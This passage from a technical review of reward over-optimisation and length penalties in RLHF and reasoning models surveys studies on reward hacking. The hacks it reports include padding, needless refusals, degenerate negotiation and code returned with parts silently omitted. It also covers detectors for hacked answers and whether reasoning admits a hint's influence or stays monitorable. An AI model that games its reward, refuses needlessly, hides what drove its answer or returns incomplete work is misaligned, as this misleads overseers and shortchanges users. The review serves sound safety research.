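PAR is Fu and colleagues' own method. It replaces the reward r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward for a response from the starting model, and averages the result over several such responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the starting model's. It cannot exceed 1, so like reward clipping it limits what the policy can gain from extreme rewards. Unlike clipping, it flattens gradually, so a response with a higher r always earns at least slightly more.

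The failed clipping method, unlike the one in *ODIN*, kept rewards within one standard deviation of their running average, so the limit could rise along with the rewards. Fu and colleagues found much less reward hacking when they gave ordinary PPO a fixed ceiling instead.

Their comparison shows that discarding the length head does not reliably prevent hacking, or even keep answers short. They tested the methods at only one KL weight, 0.005, so the comparison doesn't show that ODIN's frontier is lower. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved ordinary PPO's win rate, and ODIN might also have done better with a higher weight. The starting model also matters. In another experiment, ordinary PPO improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without collapse.

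Some later work tries to remove other biases as well as length from the reward. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ODIN as a special case that handles one known flaw. Like Singhal and colleagues, they added training pairs that rank an on-topic answer above an off-topic one. They also added pairs of off-topic answers, labelled as ties. These additions make length, bold type and stock phrases less useful for predicting the winner, without anyone having to list them in advance. A policy trained by DPO on the new reward model's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained on an ordinary reward model's choices.

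Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 methods for removing biases from rewards, including ODIN and RRM, and concluded that none had reported enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another. They recommend testing each method on at least two starting models and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the trained policy's responses as well as their correctness.

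## How to tell over-optimisation from useful improvement

A length-matched comparison can show that one method gives better answers than another, but both models may have given better answers earlier in training. The most direct test is whether a gold score falls while the proxy reward rises. Gold scores are expensive, so developers often rely on indirect signs, such as the shape of a length sweep or unusual patterns in a network's internal states.

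### Measuring the decline directly

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

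The team optimised with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the starting model, and with PPO, which changes the policy itself. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. When distance was measured as d = √KL, simple curves fitted the gold scores well. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

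| Method | Gold score, relative to the start | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL with best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

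Larger reward models delayed the peak. With reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while b fell. If a is 0.6 and b falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the KL at the peak rises from about 16 to 55, and the peak gold score rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

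However, no single KL value is the right stopping point in every case. PPO needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a value that is safe for one method may be much too low or too high for another.

When Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty weights, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, so the penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL. A heavier penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at each KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. It is still a reason for caution about any frontier plotted with proxy rewards, because the proxy frontier improved here without any improvement in the gold frontier.

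A gold score can also miss problems. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, both scores will rise as padding grows. Human labels have a similar weakness, since people may choose answers that only appear to meet their needs. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

### How the peak depends on the data

More comparisons gave better gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in gold score grows roughly as

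√min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The formula comes from a simple selection problem. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of k random answers is about √(2 log k) standard deviations above average. A KL limit of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain.

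The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The limit also depends on how much a comparison on one prompt reveals about answers to other prompts, which is hard to measure, so this relationship does not give a stopping point for a particular run.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached as they selected increasingly strongly among 8,192 answers per prompt. A linear function of √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. With noisy labels, about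 a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the linear fit explained 95–96% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

The new formula describes how high the gold score can peak, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves also describe the fall after the peak. In the theory, the ideal proxy is the best estimate of quality that the comparisons allow, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold score. The expected score can therefore fall only if the proxy makes worse use of the data. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show that the formula holds when training changes the policy.

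Collecting comparisons in several rounds may help more than collecting them all at the start, because later rounds can cover the kinds of answer the policy has begun to write. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, splitting a distance d into k rounds should add b·d·log k to the gold score if a and b stay constant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested up to four rounds with a gold model judging the comparisons in place of people. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, especially when they kept all the earlier comparisons, but a small amount remained after the fourth.

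### Signs in a length sweep

Few developers have a gold model, but many can train several policies with different length penalties and have people or a language model judge the answers. The earlier example with four possible answers shows what over-optimisation can look like in such a sweep. Quality peaked at an intermediate length, and the unpenalised policy's answers were well past that length. Cutting them almost by half raised quality, and the gap between proxy and quality grew from 0.03 at 160 tokens to 1.29 at 387. In a real sweep, each of these patterns could have a cause other than over-optimisation.

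A peak in quality should mark the length where longer answers to the same prompt stop being better on average. A similar peak could also come from a judge that favours medium-length answers, a maximum length that cuts off the endings of the longest answers, or chance. The best check on the judge is a second one with different preferences about length, ideally a group of people. Developers can deal with the cutoff by raising the maximum length or leaving out truncated answers. They can test for chance by retraining the apparent best policy and its neighbours with new random seeds and judging them on fresh prompts. They can also check that the proxy reward keeps rising beyond the peak. If it falls along with quality, the cause is probably a bad training run rather than over-optimisation.

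If the unpenalised run is past the peak, ordinary training appears to have gone too far, though developers need several seeds to rule out a single unstable run. Even a real decline may have little to do with length. The penalised policy may have moved less far from the starting model, in which case the penalty worked like early stopping, as the KL penalty did for Gao and colleagues. To check, developers can save the unpenalised policy at intervals and compare it with the penalised one at the same KL. If an earlier version of the unpenalised policy is just as good, stopping sooner would have been enough. If the penalised policy is still better, the growth in length was probably part of the problem.

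A large cut in length with no loss of quality suggests that the reward favoured padding. Small cuts are less informative, because they would barely reduce quality even if the reward model were perfect. The starting model may have been wordy before reward training, which a comparison with its average length would reveal. The quality test may also be too easy or too small to detect a loss. If the shorter model wins exactly half of 300 comparisons, its true win rate could still be as low as about 44%. Harder prompts and several different measures help, since a length penalty can lower scores on one test and leave another unchanged, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Even if quality is the same, the extra text was wasteful but did not make the answers worse, so shortening answers without losing quality does not by itself establish over-optimisation.

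A gap between proxy and gold scores that widens with length may come from random error in the reward model. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have an expected quality only 1 point above average, and answers that score 4 points above average have an expected quality 2 points above. The gap doubles from 1 to 2, but quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise cannot make the gold score fall, so a fall requires some other flaw. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better because this was true in its training data.

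To check for noise, developers first need to put proxy rewards and human preferences on the same scale. They can use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the proxy rewards into predicted win rates against the starting model, then compare these with the actual win rates. If the proxy predicts 73% and people choose the new answers 60% of the time, the gap is 13 percentage points. Developers can then sort the answers into narrow length bands. If the gap grows with the proxy reward just as fast within each band as it does overall, noise or a flaw unrelated to length is the likelier cause. If it grows mainly from one band to the next, the reward model is probably overrating length.

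### Over-optimisation that a length penalty leaves behind

The main evidence against relying on length comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven KL weights for each method and model size. In place of a gold score, they used the models' win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

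For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Models with loose KL limits did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

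Rafailov and colleagues then added Park and colleagues' length regularisation to DPO, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the frontier between win rate and KL but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The regularised model had higher length-corrected win rates but did worse than the standard model at low KL. A developer looking only at length-corrected win rates could have concluded that regularisation had solved the problem, even though quality still peaked and then fell as KL increased.

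The experiment used one model size and one task, and a preference for longer summaries could have lowered GPT-4's ratings of the regularised model. That preference would less easily explain why the win rate fell as KL grew, unless the summaries also kept getting shorter.

In another test, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward on the models' own summaries. Length was a better predictor for weaker models and for models with tighter KL limits, but the win rate fell at high KL. So among models of the same size, those that relied most on length were not the most over-optimised.

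The damage can come from answers that the training data doesn't cover. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever these two answers are equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them a probability of 50% can have the same loss as one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. In the summarisation runs, too, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate well.

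Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found a similar problem with PPO. They trained several chat models with and without a length penalty and had GPT-4 compare them with their starting models throughout training. The penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined late in training. They attribute the decline to kinds of reward hacking that don't show up in length, such as excessive caution. A needless refusal can be very short, so a length penalty does little to discourage it.

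A frontier can use a different measure to catch hacks like these. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) introduced an early example, the language-constrained reward curve, in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. They record the task reward and perplexity of each version of the model during training. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts dialogue written by people. For every perplexity limit, the curve gives the highest reward among the versions below that limit. Good models reach a high reward at low perplexity.

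One study compared ordinary word-by-word reinforcement learning with a method that learns to choose among abstract actions and leaves the part of the network that writes the words unchanged. On a set of dialogues about tasks such as booking trains, both methods succeeded about 79% of the time. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 17.1 for the word-by-word model and 5.2 for the abstract-action model. The word-by-word model had learned to string together train numbers and days, which scored well but made little sense to a reader.

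In a negotiation game, the word-by-word model earned the higher reward, 7.61 against 7.27, but it used only five different responses across all the test scenarios and repeatedly demanded the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. Zhao and colleagues' curve revealed the problem because the model's perplexity had also risen sharply. But such a curve may not reveal a reward hack written in fluent language, just as a length frontier may not reveal a short one.

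### Detectors based on internal states

Some researchers look for over-optimisation inside the networks, which doesn't require a sweep. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it. Training discourages the list from carrying information that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

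The detector measures how far a new answer's list, s, is from those of the supervised model that training started from:

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the lists for the supervised model's answers, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those lists, which describes how their numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, D, accounts for this variation. For example, if one number usually varies by 1 and another by 10, a shift of 3 in the first counts as much as a shift of 30 in the second.

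If the supervised model's lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, so each new answer's D² can be converted to a p-value. The detector flags answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01 and reports the share flagged. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of the supervised model's answers should be flagged, so a much higher share among the policy's answers means they have changed.

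Miao and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. These answers were far from the supervised model's, while the policy's other answers stayed close. During PPO with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The policy's win rates, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. The team suggests using the detector to choose training settings and decide when to stop.

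The detector works only with this kind of reward model. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. The detector also picks up difference from the supervised model, so a policy that learned a useful new habit, such as checking its own work, might also produce outliers. Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward during training kept the share of flagged answers low. This is weak evidence that the answers are better, because a low share is expected when training directly penalises the distance.

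The energy loss study uses the policy's own final layer. For each token, the layer takes in one list of numbers, h_in, and produces another, h_out. The energy loss is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens. In tests on four models, energy loss rose steadily during PPO, and answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had a larger increase than the others. People agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's labels.

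Measuring energy loss doesn't require a special reward model, but it is hard to say how much loss is too much. Ordinary answers after RLHF also tended to have higher energy loss than answers from the supervised model, so an increase alone doesn't indicate hacking. Earlier layers behaved less consistently than the final one.

The theory behind energy loss is also limited. Miao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much an answer can depend on the prompt, and this limit varies with energy loss. Up to a threshold, more energy loss lowers the limit, which fits the idea that hacked answers follow patterns the reward model scores highly, whatever the question. Above the threshold, the limit rises again, and the effect on relevance is still unknown. A drop in the limit also doesn't prove that the answers became less relevant, although the team's measurements did link excessive energy loss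 to lower relevance.

These studies relied mainly on GPT-4's labels and comparisons, and did not check either detector against a gold score. Researchers could test the detectors more strictly with Gao and colleagues' setup, by checking whether each one flags over-optimisation before or after the gold score starts to fall.

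## Reasoning models: accuracy, length and side effects

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often over thousands of tokens. When developers train one on mathematics or code with checkable rewards, they can use the same kind of check to mark its answers to new problems, which gives them something close to a gold score with little effort. If the model becomes less accurate as its answers get longer, the cause can't be a reward model that overrates length, because the rewards came from checks instead.

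With no length penalty and no KL term, the training objective is accuracy on the training problems. The best policy for that objective is at least as accurate on those problems as any policy trained with a penalty. So if a penalised policy is more accurate on the test problems, either the unpenalised run didn't reach the best policy or its gains didn't carry over to the test. The answer checks also have flaws, but the test usually shares them, so they would tend to raise training and test scores together.

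### Accuracy against average length

Nohara and colleagues varied the strength of several length controls to see where accuracy peaks. They trained three small models on mathematics: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They also trained the DeepSeek model on code. They varied the strength of RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO for the DeepSeek model on mathematics, and of ALP alone for the other combinations of model and subject. All runs for a given model and subject had the same number of training steps, and the baseline was a version of GRPO with no length penalty.

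On many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. In the clearest case, Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best ALP policy got 24.7% of its answers right at about 6,600 tokens, while the policy trained without a penalty got 19.5% right at over 12,000. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length on all four mathematics tests, and it also peaked and then fell on the code tests.

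Qwen3-1.7B, however, had only a mild peak within its ALP sweep, and the policy trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems were so hard that even the longest answers were shorter than the best length.

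The Qwen3-4B-Base results are inconsistent, because the same policies' accuracy is highest at a middle length on one year of AIME and at the greatest length on the next. Each year has only 30 problems, so the 5.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is about one and a half problems, and a few problems could move the peak. The evidence for a peak is stronger on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where it appeared with three different length controls.

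Nohara and colleagues tested two other explanations on that model. The first was that policies with short answers learned less because they process less text in the same number of steps. But heavy penalties still lowered accuracy when every run had the same computing time, which gave the short-answer policies more steps. The second was that policies with long answers lost accuracy because the test cut answers off at 32,000 tokens. Doubling the limit left the pattern unchanged, and most answers that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. The original limit therefore cut off few nearly complete answers, although answers that never finish could still account for some of the decline.

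A fourth length control, GFPO, didn't work in Nohara and colleagues' tests. It generates 16 answers to each problem and trains only on the eight shortest, yet the policy's answers grew longer than they did without it. They suspect that discarding the long answers removed the long wrong ones from training, so the policy never learned to avoid them.

### The most common answer and a single answer

To find out why accuracy stopped rising, Nohara and colleagues generated many answers to each problem and grouped the ones that agreed. Mathematical answers agree if they have the same final result, and programs agree if they produce the same outputs on a set of test inputs. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of answers that fall outside the mode.

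Suppose two policies each answer three problems ten times.

| Problem | Policy with short answers | Policy with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 wrong |
| 2 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 wrong |
| 3 | 2 right, 8 with the same wrong result | 5 right, 5 with different wrong results |
| Accuracy of single answers | 67% | 63% |
| Mode accuracy | 67% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 13% | 37% |

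The second policy's most common answer is right on every problem, including the one the first policy usually gets wrong. But its answers vary more, so a single answer is slightly less likely to be right than one from the first policy.

Nohara and colleagues found a milder version of this in most of their sweeps. Mode accuracy kept rising with length even after single-answer accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, leakage rose steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was high at the shortest and longest lengths and lowest near the length with the best single-answer accuracy. Short answers varied because the policy had not settled on a result, while long answers varied around a result that was more often correct. On AIME 2025, the Qwen models' accuracy was still rising, and mode and single-answer accuracy had not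 yet diverged.

These measurements describe the scatter but do not explain it. The scatter may arise because a policy that keeps reconsidering has more chances to find the right approach, but also more chances to abandon it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, similarly suggest that extra steps often override correct reasoning on problems that a model solves some of the time.

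The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who takes one answer should prefer the policy with the best single-answer accuracy, while someone who takes a majority vote over many answers may do better with a policy that writes longer ones. However, Nohara and colleagues compared policies at the same number of answers. One answer of 12,000 tokens uses nearly as many tokens as two of 6,600, so for the same total number of tokens, the policy with shorter answers can generate more of them to vote on.

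### Whether the best length depends on the question

An average length can hide large differences between questions. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with several values of the RLOO-LP weight α and tested each resulting policy on three problem sets, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
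| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

At α = 0.2, answers became 85% shorter on GSM8K but only 30% shorter on AIME. Arora and Zanette suggest that reasoning models waste more tokens on easy problems. The starting model wrote more than a page when asked for the sum of 1 and 1, discussing Boolean algebra, Roman numerals and Euclid before answering 2.

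However, cutting length too far also hurt accuracy on easier problems. At α = 0.4, accuracy fell by about ten points on GSM8K and MATH-500, but by only about four on AIME. The table has no clear peak at a middle length, unlike many of Nohara and colleagues' sweeps. Training lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too few for an unpenalised policy to develop the problems that Nohara and colleagues saw. The unpenalised policy's answers became shorter, which Arora and Zanette traced to a software library that divided the loss by answer length. When they removed the division, answer length stayed the same during training.

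He et al. generated 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, before training the models further. They sorted the questions by how often the model solved them, and compared each answer's length with the average length of correct answers to the same question. On questions solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it, and lower for much shorter or much longer answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference to accuracy.

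Part of that contrast arises because a question that the model always solves has the same accuracy at every length, and such questions made up 84–94% of the easy group on GSM8K. The comparison also doesn't show that length caused the errors within a question, since a model may write more because it is already stuck.

He and colleagues used the result to design a reward called CARE. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, which CARE splits into the eight shortest and the eight longest. The reward is

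correctness + d · L/L_max

where L_max is the maximum length and d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. If six of the short answers and three of the long ones are right, for example, training favours brevity on that question. On Qwen3-4B, CARE averaged 57.4% over four mathematics tests at 6,907 tokens. GRPO with no length term averaged 54.8% at 7,767 tokens, and ALP 54.9% at 7,389. CARE also had the highest average accuracy and the shortest answers on the other two models, by smaller margins on the largest. He and colleagues report one setting of ALP per model, so a full sweep might have come closer.

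CARE's choice of direction, d, is noisy. If a policy solves a question half the time and length has no effect, the longer and shorter halves of its 16 answers will still differ in accuracy about 80% of the time, and CARE will then reward length or brevity at random. When He and colleagues recalculated d from a random eight of the 16 answers, it matched a non-zero d from the full group only about three-quarters of the time. The method may work anyway because random errors in direction should roughly cancel over many questions.

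Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, focus on the hardest questions. They found that several reasoning models wrote less on questions they never solved than on questions they solved about a fifth of the time, and they attribute this to overconfidence. Their method, DDPO, rewards longer answers on hard questions and shorter ones on easy questions. If p is the share of answers that are correct and θ is the threshold between hard and easy, the rewards are

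hard (p < θ): correctness + (θ − p) · (L − μ)/L_max

easy (p ≥ θ): correctness − p · (L − μ)/L_max

Here μ is the average length of correct answers to questions of the same difficulty. The adjustment stops above a maximum length on hard questions and below a minimum length on easy ones. Compared with GRPO, DDPO made answers 12% shorter on average and raised accuracy by 1.85 points.

Xia and colleagues justify the target with a short proof. Suppose accuracy is a concave function of length, f(L), that peaks at L*. A policy's average accuracy then can't exceed f(L*), and it reaches that value only if every answer has length L*. They conclude that training should move the average length towards L* and reduce the spread. However, if accuracy falls off faster on one side of the peak than on the other, a policy whose lengths vary does better with an average slightly to the gentler side of L*.

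He and colleagues found that extra length brought little on the hardest questions, while Xia and colleagues deliberately encourage it there. Both may be right, because the first result concerns answers that an existing model already gives, and longer attempts during training could turn up solutions the model would otherwise miss. But DDPO is risky when all the model's answers to a question are wrong. The answers then differ only in their length reward, so the weight on that reward cancels, as it did for ALP under GRPO, and training pushes at full strength towards longer wrong answers, up to the maximum length. When He and colleagues rewarded length on every question, later gains in length tended to come with more repetition.

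### A penalty pushed too far

Correctness minus a length penalty is itself a proxy for answers that are good and short, and a policy can raise it by giving up more quality than the developer intended. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an example in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GRPO and a penalty of 0.005 per token. The last column of the table subtracts that penalty from accuracy on GSM8K.

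| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell by 18 points while the penalised score rose. At this penalty weight, cutting 49 tokens raises the score as much as gaining 24.5 points of accuracy, which more than offsets the loss. The optimisation worked correctly, but the weight was too large for a model whose answers were already short.

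Too much pressure to shorten answers can eventually make them longer again. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the reward 1 − L/L_max for correct answers and −L/L_max for wrong ones. Answers became shorter at first and stayed about as accurate. Later the average length began to rise again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. They conjecture that continued compression had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, which led to incoherent text on more and more questions. A developer who saw only the final average length might think the penalty had been too weak and increase it.

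Moderate pressure on length can remove text that the model doesn't need. *ExpThink* (2026) counted words that mark hesitation or a change of course, such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its training method cut these words by 78.8%, while reasoning steps fell by 63.1% and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Hesitation words fell more than steps did, so the remaining reasoning was more direct as well as shorter. On MATH-500, responses became 79.8% shorter for the easiest problems and 65.4% shorter for the hardest.

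### Shortcuts on other tasks

A mathematics test can miss damage that appears on other tasks. In 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with the RLOO-LP reward at α = 0.4. The model maintained its accuracy on AIME 2025. The researchers then gave it a 2,500-token text containing one misspelt word, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling mistakes.

The original model recited the text word by word and got the count right in 94 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 for the trained model. In half of its failures, the trained model checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no mistakes. It chose this approach at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty affected its plan as well as its wording. When told to work step by step, it returned to checking each word.

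The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the drop might have come from the mathematics training itself rather than the penalty.

A second task does include that control. The model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. On two of the exercises, the most heavily compressed model did much worse. It usually made the requested change, copied the class up to that point and then stopped, leaving out the later methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, performance recovered fully.

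The model therefore did the part of the task that required thought but skipped the copying, so the code it returned was missing pieces. The reward for mathematics did not discourage such omissions, since a correct final answer earned full marks however much working the model left out. A second language model read the reasoning but could not predict the omission from it.

In 100 ordinary conversations from real users, the researchers found similar rates of confident errors, confusion and missing information in answers from the penalised and unpenalised models. On requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised model gave more short, flat refusals and fewer explained ones, but refused about as often overall.

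### Whether the reasoning admits to a hint

Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. This works only if the reasoning reflects what led to the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

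Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. The two researchers who ran the spelling test found the opposite on Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model, using 5,000 questions and several kinds of hint. The more a model's answers had shortened on MATH-500, the more often its reasoning mentioned using the hint.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as faithful reasoning. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later study had a language model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. "The professor says B, but I should work this out for myself" counts as faithful under the first test but not the second.

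| Reasoning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but doesn't rely on it | 40 | 15 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Faithful by keyword | 60% | 45% |
| Faithful by stated reliance | 20% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how both findings can be true of one model. A penalty that removes passing remarks lowers the first rate, and the second rate can rise at the same time. The later study tested this on Arora and Zanette's trained models. With the keyword measure, it reproduced all but one of their figures to within the margin of error. With the stricter measure, faithfulness rose with the penalty for every kind of hint.

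The same model's keyword rate also differed quite a lot depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The researchers had to try several positions before they could match Arora and Zanette's results. For their own tests, the researchers put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. Studies that place the hint differently could therefore get different results even with the same definition of faithfulness.

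Neither measure is clearly the right one. Even a passing mention of the professor is a useful warning to someone monitoring a model, and the keyword test catches it. But reasoning that mentions the hint and then claims not to have relied on it is misleading if the hint decided the answer. Both rates also cover only the answers that switched. If a penalty changes which questions the hint can sway, either rate may change even though the model reasons just as openly as before.

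Shorter reasoning explained only part of the increase in faithfulness. Among answers of similar length, the penalised versions of Qwen3-4B were still more faithful than the original, and at the strongest penalty about 59% of the increase remained after adjusting for length. The researchers found no convincing cause. The model is very unlikely to have learned to admit to hints from the reward itself, because the reward applied only to mathematics problems without hints.

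*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested several models with three kinds of length pressure: a fixed limit, a target for each example, and a reward for being shorter than other answers in the group. It defines faithfulness as how well the reasoning reflects the model's decisions on related questions. Faithfulness fell in most settings, mainly because the trained models were less consistent. Monitorability, which is whether the reasoning reveals that a change to the prompt altered the answer, held up better, and much shorter reasoning still mentioned the influence. The hint test is closer to a test of monitorability, so the later study's result on Qwen3-4B is less surprising than the word "faithfulness" makes it seem.

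### Whether people can follow the reasoning

A model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning and still leave out steps that a reader needs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons that reasoning may become harder to monitor over time. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters and is much larger than the other models in this section.

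The model was trained on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a length penalty that applied only when all eight answers to a question were correct. Answers up to the group's median length kept their full reward. Above the median, the penalty rose steadily with length, and the longest answer lost its whole reward. A language model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person could follow it). The combined score is the square root of their product, so a 4 for legibility and a 3 for coverage give 3.46.

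| Measure | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning length on GPQA (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Combined score, GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Combined score, AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The reasoning became two-thirds shorter and stayed fairly easy to follow, but some of the missing steps mattered. In one answer about a hydrogen atom, the compressed reasoning included the rule that allowed several intermediate states but covered only one of them.

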